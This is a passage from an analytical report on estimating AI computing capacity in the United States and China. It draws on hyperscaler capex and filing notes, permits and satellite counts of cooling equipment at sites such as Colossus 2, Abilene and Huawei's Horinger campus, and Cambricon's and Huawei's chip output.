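Other totals for the same year differ for similar reasons. Chan's April figure of $650 billion cited a February Reuters report, published before the companies raised their guidance. A July estimate by the data firm FactSet came to nearly $800 billion because it included finance leases and customer prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). Whether these totals can be compared with a Chinese one depends on what each includes.

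### How much of the money buys chips

Amazon's total is the hardest to interpret. Of the $78.7 billion it spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud division, AWS. That is 65%, although Fitzgerald writes "over 73%". Much of the rest went to warehouses and other retail infrastructure, and AWS also runs websites and databases that don't need AI chips.

Google said the "vast majority" of its third-quarter capex went to technical infrastructure. About 65% of that was for servers and networking equipment, and the other 35% was for data centers. Even if all $51.4 billion of capex had gone to technical infrastructure, servers and networking would have cost about $33 billion. Google must have spent less than that on AI chips, because the total also includes ordinary servers, switches and cables.

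Google's capex is also a poor guide to how many chips it has, because it designs its own, called TPUs. It spent only $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025, out of about $90 billion of capex. Epoch AI thinks Google's total spending on TPU-based data centers was probably several times the cost of the TPUs.

The bias is in the opposite direction for Oracle. The company told investors that it spends the "vast majority" of its capex on equipment, because it leases its land, buildings and power. A dollar of Oracle's capex therefore probably buys more chips than a dollar of Meta's.

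One crude way to estimate AI's share of capex is to assume that other spending hasn't changed since before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Oracle's capex has grown roughly fivefold since then, and the other hyperscalers' three- to fourfold. On that assumption, AI accounts for about 80% of Oracle's capex and 67–75% of the others'. These shares are probably too high, since Oracle says other parts of its cloud business are growing too. They include buildings and power equipment for AI as well as chips.

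CoreWeave is a better case for estimating the chips' share of capital spending, because nearly everything it buys is for AI. It planned to spend $30–35 billion in 2026 and to add about 850 megawatts of capacity, which is $35–41 million per megawatt. At the 2,080 watts per chip that Epoch AI assumes, a megawatt runs about 480 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which would cost about $18 million at the Blackwell price used in the previous section. So even at CoreWeave, chips might make up only 43–51% of capital spending. This estimate is rough because some of the 2026 money will pay for capacity that opens in 2027 and the newest chips have different prices.

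Companies can also record equipment as an asset long before it does any computing. Google's parent company, Alphabet (2026), reported $122.8 billion of property not yet ready for use at the end of June 2026, up from $78.6 billion at the end of 2025. Most of it was technical infrastructure under construction or assembly. The $44 billion increase equals more than half of the $80.6 billion that Alphabet spent on capex in those six months. Alphabet says the time between purchase and use can range from months to years, so a jump in capex may not produce a jump in working compute that year.

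### Checking Nvidia purchases against capex

Microsoft and Meta rely mainly on Nvidia for AI chips, so their capex can be used to check Epoch AI's estimates of who buys Nvidia's products. If the estimates are right, each company's implied spending on Nvidia should be a plausible share of its capex.

The example below uses round numbers for 2025, when Nvidia's Data Center revenue was roughly $200 billion.

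| | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of Nvidia's Data Center revenue | 21% | 13% |
| Implied spending on Nvidia | $42 billion | $26 billion |
| Total capex | $110 billion | $72 billion |
| Nvidia's part of capex | 38% | 36% |

Both results are plausible. In Epoch AI's own version of the calculation, Nvidia's portion of the companies' capex grew quickly through 2023 and reached 30% in 2024, as one would expect if AI was taking up more of their budgets. Epoch AI raised Meta's share from 11% to about 13% because of this calculation, as mentioned in the previous section.

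But Epoch AI also estimated Nvidia purchases from capex, and got about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. This version of the check gives the original figure for Meta, while the other supports the higher figure of 13%. The difference is about $4 billion a year, less than 6% of Meta's capex, and nobody knows the mix of Meta's spending well enough to say which figure is right. The check can only catch large errors, such as a claim that Microsoft bought 40% of Nvidia's output, which would have required Microsoft to spend about $80 billion of its $110 billion capex on Nvidia.

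Epoch AI had fewer outside estimates for Oracle, so it relied more on capex. Oracle spent about half as much as Meta, which would suggest a 6% share of Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI raised that to 7–8% because so much of Oracle's capex goes to equipment. At that share, Oracle would have bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. About half of them would have gone to the Abilene campus it runs for OpenAI, which seems reasonable because Abilene is Oracle's largest site and OpenAI is its largest customer.

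The check barely narrows the range of possible Nvidia purchases by Google. Google's 2025 capex was about $18 billion higher than Meta's, but it probably spent well over $18 billion on TPU data centers. The accounts are therefore consistent with Google buying less from Nvidia than Meta did, but they don't establish how much Google bought.

### What American capex leaves out

Some of these companies spend more on capex than their operations bring in as cash. Google's third-quarter capex was 121% of its operating cash flow, and the company raised $12.4 billion from shares and $28.7 billion from notes, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. The companies therefore have good reason to rent data centers that somebody else has paid for. Such a data center may appear in the tenant's capex only years later, or never.

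Much of it appears in the notes to the accounts, which follow the main financial statements. The table uses Google as an example. The June amounts come directly from Alphabet's filing, and the September amounts come from the next filing, as reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

| Obligation | Where to look in the filing | June 30, 2026 | September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
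| Purchase commitments | note on commitments; discussion of cash needs | $811.0 billion | $924.4 billion |
| Leases that have not begun | note on leases | $85.2 billion | $130.5 billion |
| Backstops and guarantees | notes on derivatives and on commitments | $51.4 billion | $98.5 billion |

The purchase commitments are mostly long-term contracts and open orders for technical infrastructure and inventory, but they also cover energy and content licences. Many will become capex when the goods arrive, so adding them to future capex would count that equipment twice. At the end of June, $200.7 billion of the total was short-term, about as much as Google plans to spend on capex in all of 2026.

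Leases reveal compute that Google will use but not own. As of June, Google had committed $85.2 billion to leases that had not yet begun, three and a half times what it still owed on leases already running. The new leases are mainly for data centers, start between 2026 and 2031, and last between one and 26 years. Because their lengths vary so much, dividing the total by a typical rent would not show how many megawatts they cover. In June Google also signed a short-term lease worth about $5.8 billion, which it lists separately.

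A backstop is a promise to cover certain payments if another company defaults. Google has provided backstops for data centers that it neither owns nor rents. If there is a default, Google may take over the lease or sublet it. Until then, the cost of the building appears in someone else's accounts. Google's backstops and guarantees nearly doubled between June and September. They suggest that Google is helping to finance a lot of compute for others, but the amounts show the most it could have to pay, not the cost of the data centers.

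Jointly owned project companies are harder to follow. Under American accounting rules, a company includes such an entity in its own accounts only if it directs the activities that most affect the entity's finances. Alphabet says it has leases and backstops with data center entities that it doesn't direct, so it leaves those entities out. It explains where to find the related obligations in its note on "variable interest entities", the accounting term for these companies.

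Meta has a similar arrangement for data centers in Louisiana and Texas, with an expected cost of $41 billion. It owns 20% of the projects and has committed to pay the same share of the cost, or about $8 billion. It will start paying rent on the Texas site in 2028 and the Louisiana one in 2029. Other investors will pay the remaining $33 billion or so, which won't be in Meta's capex during construction. Fitzgerald wasn't sure whether even Meta's own 20% would be included. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) notes that Meta counts principal payments on finance leases as capex, so part of the rent could eventually be included.

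Capex figures also exclude the TPUs that Google buys to resell, because those chips go into inventory. Google told investors that spending on inventory for TPU sales had reduced its cash flow in the third quarter. Google also has a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which it holds a minority stake, so some of its future revenue will come from a company that it partly owns.

Capex usually measures cash paid, so it can leave out equipment that has arrived but has not been paid for. Alphabet owed $16.2 billion for property and equipment at the end of June, up from $8.9 billion six months earlier.

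### What AI developers' prospectuses add

A prospectus is often the first audited record of what an AI developer pays to rent compute. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Anthropic filed to go public that October. When a company rents chips to train a model, it normally records the rent as a research expense, so research costs and future commitments are the first places to look for compute spending in these documents.

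Adding those bills to the hyperscalers' capex would double-count some spending. If Anthropic rents TPUs from Google, Google's capex includes the chips and Anthropic's costs include the rent. The same contract may also appear in Google's backlog, the $567.7 billion that customers have promised to pay it.

Investments between the companies make this worse. Alphabet has promised an unnamed private company up to $20 billion if that company meets certain milestones by 2030. If the company spent the money on Google's cloud, the same sum would count as Alphabet's investment, the company's compute spending and Alphabet's revenue. Rent is more useful for showing who uses the chips. Estimating the number of chips from rent requires the hourly price, and large customers negotiate their own prices.

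### Chinese state money

Chinese companies' accounts leave out state spending, which provides much of the money for chips and computing centers in China. The state spends through bodies that publish different kinds of information and often fund each other.

The best-known Chinese state fund for chips is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund". Company registration records from May 2024 list capital of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for its third phase. This money is for the semiconductor industry, including factories and their equipment. It may help China make more AI chips years later, but the amount doesn't show how many anyone has bought.

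Chan mentions a newer fund that is larger and broader, a $138 billion national venture capital guidance fund with robots and other physical uses of AI as a key target. The figure corresponds to the trillion yuan that the government said in March 2025 it hoped to attract, partly from local governments and private investors. The fund is supposed to run for 20 years, so even if it reaches its target, it would invest an average of about $7 billion a year across several industries. It would therefore be misleading to compare the $138 billion total with the $720–740 billion that four American companies plan to spend in a single year.

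China's three large telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, are easier to follow. They are state-controlled but listed, so they publish their capex and tell investors about their spending on computing as well as mobile networks. The computing spending includes ordinary cloud servers as well as AI hardware.

Local government spending is the hardest to total. Some local governments help build computing centers, and some give companies vouchers toward the cost of renting compute. The evidence is scattered across budgets, tenders and press announcements, and announcements often give a center's planned size but not how much of it was built.

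Suppose a state fund invests 1 billion yuan in a chip designer, which then sells 1 billion yuan of chips to China Mobile. A city pays 200 million yuan in vouchers to help local companies rent those chips. Adding up the announcements gives 2.2 billion yuan of AI investment, but there are only 1 billion yuan of chips. To avoid double counting, an analyst has to count spending at only one point in the chain. The best point for measuring compute is the chip purchase, because the fund invests before the chips are sold and the vouchers only affect who pays to use them.

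Totals for Chinese AI investment are hard to compare because they cover different kinds of spending. An estimate limited to the large internet companies leaves out state spending, while one that includes chip funds counts factories as well as data centers. Treating multi-year targets as annual spending inflates the total further.

### What the same money buys in each country

Even an accurate total in dollars would be a poor guide to compute, because Chinese and American buyers haven't had access to the same chips. At the prices used in the previous section for fiscal 2025, $1 billion would buy about 27,000 Blackwells, 35,000 H100s or 82,000 H20s. The Blackwells would provide 67,000 H100e of computing power, but the H20s only 12,000. A Chinese company limited to H20s would therefore get less than a fifth as much rated compute per dollar as a company buying Blackwells. The H20 compares much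 better at serving users, the work it does best.

Tencent told investors in November 2025 that its capex for the year would be lower than planned because of the supply of AI chips. Low capex at a Chinese company can therefore reflect either weak demand for compute or a shortage of chips.

Chinese companies can get around part of the shortage by renting chips abroad, which moves the capital spending into American companies' accounts. When ByteDance rents chips from Oracle, for example, Oracle records their purchase as capital spending, and ByteDance records only the rent.

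## Data centers seen through permits, utility records and satellite images

An AI data center is hard to hide. A large one can use as much electricity as a city and turns nearly all of it into heat, so it needs permits, a power supply and, usually, rows of cooling equipment outdoors. Analysts can estimate how much power a site has from permits, utility records and satellite images of the cooling equipment. To estimate the number of chips from the power, they usually have to guess which chips are inside.

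### What American records yield

A company that builds a data center in the United States needs permission from several local and state authorities, and many of them post the documents online.

| Record | What it usually gives | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit | Number and capacity of generators and turbines; sometimes blueprints and the owner's name | Backup capacity may be well below the site's peak power |
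| Grid connection request | Megawatts requested | The site may get less, or make its own power |
| Utility commission filing | Power plants and lines that a utility wants to build for a customer | The utility often withholds the customer's name |
| Building permit | Floor area, declared cost, expected completion date | The cost may leave out most of the equipment |
| Tax agreement | Promised investment and timetable | The company may change its plans |
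| Property deed | Buyer, acreage, sometimes the price | The buyer may be an unknown subsidiary |

Air permits are often the most informative records. Data centers keep diesel generators in case the main supply fails, and because these pollute the air, the owner has to list them for the regulator. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak power, but according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than that. Gas turbines need air permits too.

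Building permits are better evidence of dates than of size. In March 2026 xAI filed a $659 million permit for a 312,000-square-foot building in Memphis, according to *xAI*, a page in Baxtel's data center directory. Epoch AI assumes that construction costs about $12 million per megawatt of IT power (the electricity that computing equipment uses, excluding cooling and other overhead). At that rate, $659 million would pay for about 55 megawatts, but Epoch AI expects the next building on the site to add nearly 600. If that is the same building, the declared cost must leave out most of the cooling and power equipment.

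Most of these documents describe plans, which can change. OpenAI, for example, pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

### Colossus 2, from land purchase to chip count

Colossus 2, which xAI (now part of SpaceX) developed in Memphis, is the largest known AI data center in the world. Unusually many public records document it.

Early records gave little idea of how large the data center would be. In February 2025, CTC Property LLC bought 186 acres on Tulane Road for $79.9 million, according to Urban Renewal Atlas' *South Memphis*. In May, the city's utility was studying grid connections of 260 megawatts to 1.1 gigawatts, and xAI hadn't submitted a final request, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. A year later, the site still had no grid power.

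Pictures of the site were confusing too. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* pointed out that they showed neither a substation nor turbines. xAI had put the turbines at a former power plant in Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi.

Mississippi's environmental regulator, MDEQ, didn't require a permit for xAI's first turbines in the state, so no permit application listed them. MDEQ's July 2025 letter to xAI, *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025), treats the turbines as mobile, because they would stay on trailers, and temporary, because each would be on site for less than 12 months. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is challenging the lack of permits in court. Its complaint (NAACP, 2026) alleges that xAI and a subsidiary installed 27 turbines between August and December 2025 without the permits that the law requires.

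MDEQ issued a permit in March 2026 for 41 permanent turbines with a capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. By mid-May xAI had installed none of them and instead had about 1.3 gigawatts of temporary turbines. An analyst who relied on the permit would have estimated the capacity roughly correctly, but only because the two totals happened to be close.

Even the number of temporary turbines was unclear. When the NAACP and its allies sued in April, they believed there were 33. MDEQ then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. Some of the increase is probably real, since xAI was adding turbines that spring.

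The chip count came from SpaceX's filing to go public, which lists the chips and power for each phase of the site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* assumes that the listed power is what the AI servers use, multiplies it by 1.14 to cover the rest of the computing equipment, and counts each chip as about 2.5 H100e.

| Phase | Chips | Server power | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running by October 2025 | 110,000 | 210 MW | 239 MW | 278,000 |
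| Added by April 2026 | 110,000 | 220 MW | 251 MW | 278,000 |
| Added by June 2026 | 220,000 | 400 MW | 456 MW | 556,000 |
| Total | 440,000 | 830 MW | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

SpaceX gave the figures for the last phase as minimums and described it as the next expansion. Epoch AI counted it as complete in June because images showed enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power and enough turbines for about 900. Both are slightly below 946 megawatts, but well within the error of this kind of estimate. Cleanview's count is higher, at roughly 550,000 chips. By late November Epoch AI had raised its estimate to 1,246 megawatts and 1,475,000 H100e, which would be more than 580,000 chips.

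### What hides American sites

xAI bought its land through companies with unfamiliar names. MZX Tech LLC acquired the Southaven power plant site for $10, according to the newsletter Infrastructure Research's *The Factory That Changed Everything*, so not even the recorded price was a clue. But the link to xAI isn't hard to find. The NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) lists the same Palo Alto address for both companies, and names Brent Mayo as MZX Tech's manager. Mayo is also the xAI vice president to whom MDEQ addressed its letter about the turbines.

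Confidentiality agreements can hide a project early on. Developers commonly ask local officials to sign them before talks begin, and a project may get through land purchases and zoning under a code name. Such secrecy probably delays discovery more than it prevents it, because the developer eventually has to apply for permits and put up a building.

Not every local government publishes its permits, and Infrastructure Research found neither of MZX Tech's Southaven properties in the building permit system it searched. A covered fence surrounded xAI's Southaven site when a photographer for Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI's Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines* visited in February 2026, but a fence doesn't block the view from satellites.

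Hiding which AI developer rents a data center is much easier than hiding the building, and the tenant is often secret. Colossus 2 is an exception only because SpaceX disclosed in its filing that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity there and at the older Colossus 1.

Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside, so Epoch AI can't apply its usual method to them. Trainium is also the chip whose sales Epoch AI is least sure about. Sites below about 100 megawatts are easy to miss and could add up to a lot of compute.

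### From cooling equipment to chips

Epoch AI publishes its method for estimating compute from satellite images. SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images in its model, but sells the model to companies, as the Federation of American Scientists notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

The first step is to find the site. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent enough to show when land clearing begins, but too coarse to show equipment. Sharper commercial images show the cooling units, rows of backup generators and substation that distinguish a data center from a warehouse. In China the substation is often inside a building, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.

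The analyst then counts the cooling units and the fans on each one, which works best when a pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI has worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type and the number and size of its fans. The site's IT power follows from that:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

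The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts of heat removal.

The last step, as with CoreWeave, is to divide the building's power by the power each chip needs. The images don't show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI infers the model from the owner and the date, assuming that chips go into use about three months after they are sold. Each building at Abilene has about 103 megawatts of IT power. At 2,080 watts per B200, that is enough for about 49,500 chips, or 124,000 H100e. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, published by Epoch AI, estimates 127,000.

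Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be up to twice or as little as half what the model predicts. In practice, the model's results have been between 77% and 118% of the figures from other evidence, but Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those figures, so they aren't an independent test. More broadly, Epoch AI judges that an estimate of IT power has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

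Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, it estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

The dates when buildings began operating are also uncertain. Crusoe, the company building Abilene, announced on September 30, 2025 that the first phase was live. That phase has two buildings with about 100,000 chips in total, which probably explains the count given earlier for that month. But trucks and construction equipment were still around the second building in late September, so Epoch AI now counts only 50,000 chips until December. Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts. Epoch AI counts the other two as operating from November 1 because earlier buildings took about seven months to start operating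 after reaching the same stage. A quarter of Abilene's current total of 1,019,000 H100e therefore depends on an assumed construction schedule.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Few of the American documents have a published Chinese equivalent, so estimates for Chinese sites rely more on satellite images. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China.

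The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the northern zone have so few cooling towers that they are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, and Cottier and Bye left them out. In August 2026, the other two zones had four buildings that appeared finished, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

Cooling capacity is only an upper limit, because some racks may be empty. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* therefore multiplies it by about 76%, the reported rack occupancy for the Horinger New Area, the development zone that includes the campus. That reduces 286 megawatts to about 217, or 170 for the three buildings in use. The 76% is an average for the zone, so Huawei's AI buildings could be fuller or emptier. With every rack full, the three buildings would have about 224 megawatts and 107,000 H100e instead of 170 megawatts and 81,000.

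To tell whether a building is running, Epoch AI looks for water vapor above its cooling towers and for moving fans. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured ghost images. Parked cars and the absence of construction equipment also help. In March 2026 Building 4 had its cooling towers, but there was no vapor and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI didn't yet count it.

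| Date | Building | Evidence | IT power so far | H100e so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | moving fans | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 4 | moving fans, parked cars | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 5 | moving fans | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 | 2 | local government notice | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 | 6 | past construction times | 351 MW | 141,000 |

The last two rows are forecasts. For Building 2, a local government announced around September 23 that the "completion acceptance filing" was done. Epoch AI took this to mean the structure was finished and allowed three more months for installing servers. The notice is a Chinese counterpart to an American building record, but it helps establish only the date.

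To estimate the number of chips, Cottier and Bye assumed that each building holds the chips Huawei was selling about four months before the building opened. That gives 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in the three running buildings. The 910Cs would be almost 12% of the total Epoch AI thinks Huawei had sold by the end of March, a plausible share for Huawei's own flagship campus. Huawei's documents also mention servers made for training and running large models. Still, the 90% interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents.

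Even the top of that range is less than a tenth of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI has since raised its figure for the American site, so the share is now about 5.5%.

### Why a megawatt buys less compute at Horinger

Horinger has 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts of IT power, or 476 H100e per megawatt. One building at Abilene has about 1,237 H100e per megawatt of IT power, 2.6 times as many. Epoch AI used a lower Abilene figure for CoreWeave, 864, which would make the gap 1.8-fold. That figure appears to come from dividing the building's 127,000 H100e by its total power of 147 megawatts, which includes cooling, so it is not comparable with the Horinger figure.

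| Site | Main chips | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 557 |
| Horinger | Ascend 910C, some 910B | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |

The difference is in the chips. Dividing IT power by the number of chips gives about 1,500 watts per Huawei chip at Horinger and 2,000 watts per Nvidia chip at Abilene. The Huawei chip therefore needs three-quarters as much power but is rated for less than a third as much computation. Rack occupancy doesn't affect the ratio of compute to power, because Epoch AI reduces both by the same percentage. It is less clear why the ratio is 17% better at the Ulanqab site than at Horinger, since the chips are nearly the same. Horinger's few 910Bs can't explain the whole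 gap, so Epoch AI may have made different assumptions about how much power the rest of the equipment needs.

This makes the guess about which chips a site uses more important in China than in the United States. If Horinger's 170 megawatts ran Nvidia's latest chips instead, the estimate from the same images would be about 210,000 H100e. Nvidia chips are very unlikely at a campus that Huawei owns, but an analyst can be less sure of that at a site with an unknown tenant.

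### Ulanqab and the DeepSeek project

Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 kilometres from Beijing, had attracted 84 data center projects by the end of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). The local statistics bureau reports that internet data services used 4 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in the first half of 2026, 85% more than a year earlier.

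That is an average of about 920 megawatts over six months. Data centers typically average 60–80% of their capacity, and Epoch AI assumes that total power is 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power. On those assumptions, the city had between 0.8 and 1.3 gigawatts of IT capacity. If all of it ran chips like Horinger's, it would provide about 400,000 to 600,000 H100e. The real number is probably lower, because some of the city's data centers do storage and backup, which need few AI chips.

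*Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026), a Xinhua article in People's Daily Online, gives an official total of 363,000 petaflops of computing power in Inner Mongolia by August 2026. Epoch AI's estimates for two sites there, Horinger and VNET Bayin, add up to about 403,000 petaflops of 8-bit operations, more than the total for the whole region. The most likely explanation is that the official total counts 16-bit operations, which AI chips generally perform at half the speed. The two sites would then account for a little over half of the region's total. But Epoch AI's estimates could also be too high, or the official count could leave some sites out.

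Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* also shows how little images reveal about a tenant. VNET is a data center company, and Epoch AI names ByteDance as the possible owner and user of the chips but labels this speculative. The opening dates are also less certain than Horinger's, since they are mostly based on the assumption that a building begins operating three months after its structure is complete.

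There is not yet much to photograph at the city's best-known project. In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, planned to add about one gigawatt of capacity in Ulanqab by building its own facilities and renting others. The report relied on unnamed sources, who expected part of the project to open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to iFeng's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026). DeepSeek didn't comment.

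Huxiu's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026) reports that DeepSeek began advertising data center jobs in Ulanqab in April, and that city officials have listed it among the companies with model-training projects there. Huxiu infers that DeepSeek was already using other companies' buildings in the city. A later job advert mentioned building a gigawatt-scale campus, although the job could have been based in Hangzhou, Beijing or Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek's presence in Ulanqab and its interest in a site of this size are therefore fairly well established, but claims about the new campus's location, timetable and chips still rely on anonymous sources.

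TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites sources who described an order of at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, which also draws on Bloomberg, gives neither a number nor a model and notes that nobody has confirmed a signed contract.

Epoch AI's forecast for Building 6 at Horinger, which is supposed to use the same chip, implies about 0.5 H100e and 1,800 watts per chip. At those rates, 160,000 chips would provide about 80,000 H100e, roughly what Horinger has now, and need less than 300 megawatts. Either the reported order covers only the first part of the campus, or the one-gigawatt figure is a long-term goal.

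### How much of each country the surveys cover

Estimating a national total from known sites requires knowing how many are missing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems that came into use between 2019 and early 2025, using data mostly from company announcements and other public reports. The United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset and China 15%, but the dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total.

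The dataset covers 10% of Chinese computing performance for 2023 and 20% for 2024, based on a national estimate by the market research firm IDC. The researchers think American coverage is similar, but they found no reliable national total to check it against. If coverage in each country could be anywhere from 10% to 20%, the fivefold American lead in the data is consistent with a true lead of 2.5-fold to tenfold.

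Coverage was also very uneven within each country. The survey included about 43% of the chips Meta was reported to have, but less than 5% of Google's Nvidia chips, 3% of ByteDance's and none of Tencent's. It included almost none of China's H20s, H800s and A800s. This is partly because many Chinese announcements give a system's performance but not its chips. Others omit the numerical precision, give one total for several sites, or count server racks.

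Pilz and colleagues withheld their method for finding Chinese systems, along with any details that would identify those systems, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had been edited or replaced with malware. The precaution is understandable, but outsiders can't check the Chinese entries as they can the American ones. Chinese owners also had reason to be secretive, since several Chinese supercomputing organisations came under US sanctions after announcing new machines. In 2022 China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, an international ranking of supercomputers.

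Epoch AI's current database covers more compute, an estimated 46% of the world's total in December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of its 99 sites are in the United States. To make up for this, Epoch AI includes smaller sites abroad than it does in the United States, but it doesn't give a separate coverage figure for China.

The Federal Reserve staff's lower bound for Chinese capacity, which came from an earlier version of Epoch AI's data, seems to have fallen further below the true figure over time. Recorded Chinese capacity grew more than sixfold during 2024, but by only 3% between December 2024 and July 2025, while American capacity grew by 52%. The series has no Chinese values for the six months in between. China probably kept building while fewer of its new systems could be verified, although it may have slowed down.

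## Chips made in China

Analysts can also count Chinese-made chips through the companies that design them. How well this works depends mainly on whether the company is listed. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer listed in Shanghai, publishes the number of units it sells each year. Huawei sells several times as many AI chips but publishes no count, so analysts estimate its output from the silicon and memory it could get.

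### Cambricon, from its annual report

Cambricon sold 117,436 units in 2025, according to its annual report. Nearly all its revenue comes from one AI chip, the Siyuan 590, but the unit count also includes "edge" chips, which are small, cheap and meant for use outside data centers. Epoch AI estimates the number of edge chips from their revenue.

The growth rates in the report imply that Cambricon made 25,042 units in 2024 and sold 38,943. Epoch AI treats the 25,042 as Siyuan 590s and the other 13,901 as edge chips. Edge chips brought in 6.54 million yuan that year, or about 471 yuan ($65) each. In 2025 they brought in 3.39 million yuan, which at the same price means about 7,204 chips. That leaves:

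117,436 − 7,204 = 110,232 Siyuan 590s

110,232 × 0.26 H100e per chip = about 28,700 H100e

The split for 2024 is the weak step in this estimate, because the 25,042 units are everything Cambricon made that year, and some of the other 13,901 could have been older stock of any kind. But this hardly affects the result, since the count of Siyuan 590s would be only 6.5% higher if Cambricon had sold no edge chips in 2025.

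The 2024 figure also fits reports about Cambricon's largest customer, widely thought to be ByteDance. That customer provided 79.1% of revenue in 2024, and ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s that year. If ByteDance paid the same price as other customers, Cambricon sold about 25,300 chips (20,000 ÷ 0.791). Epoch AI suspects that ByteDance got a steep discount, but even a 20% discount would lower the estimate only to about 24,200.

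The number of chips sold can be worked out from the accounts to within a few percent, but the chip's speed is less certain. The ratio of 0.26 comes from an article that gives 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A slide attributed to Cambricon's co-founder gives 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the chip runs 8-bit operations at twice that rate, the ratio would be about 0.35, and the same chips would amount to 38,000 H100e, a third more than Epoch AI's estimate.

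Between annual reports, Cambricon (寒武纪) discloses revenue but not unit counts. Its quarterly report, *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), gives revenue of 9.53 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026. At the 2025 average price of about 58,800 yuan, that would be roughly 160,000 Siyuan 590s, or fewer if prices have risen. Bloomberg had reported a target of 500,000 chips for the year, including up to 300,000 590s and newer 690s.

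Cambricon seems to expect much larger sales. Its inventory grew from 8.25 billion to 11.67 billion yuan between June and September, and it owed suppliers far more than at the start of the year. 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) takes this as a sign that the company is locking in manufacturing capacity. The inventory could also be silicon waiting for memory, and the quarterly figures don't distinguish the two. 郑 (2026) reports in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* that Cambricon has also set a target of at least 100 billion yuan of revenue over 2026 to 2028. It is on course for about 13 billion in 2026, so it would have to average more than 40 billion a year over the next two years.

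### Huawei's wafers, dies and memory

The main models of Huawei's Ascend chips have been the 910B and the more powerful 910C. Each contains one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed data to the dies. Factories print dies on round wafers, and the share that works is called the yield. A 910B needs one die and four stacks of memory, and a 910C needs two dies and eight stacks. Output is then roughly:

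dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield + dies from abroad

chips = dies ÷ dies per chip, or HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip, whichever is smaller, minus losses in packaging

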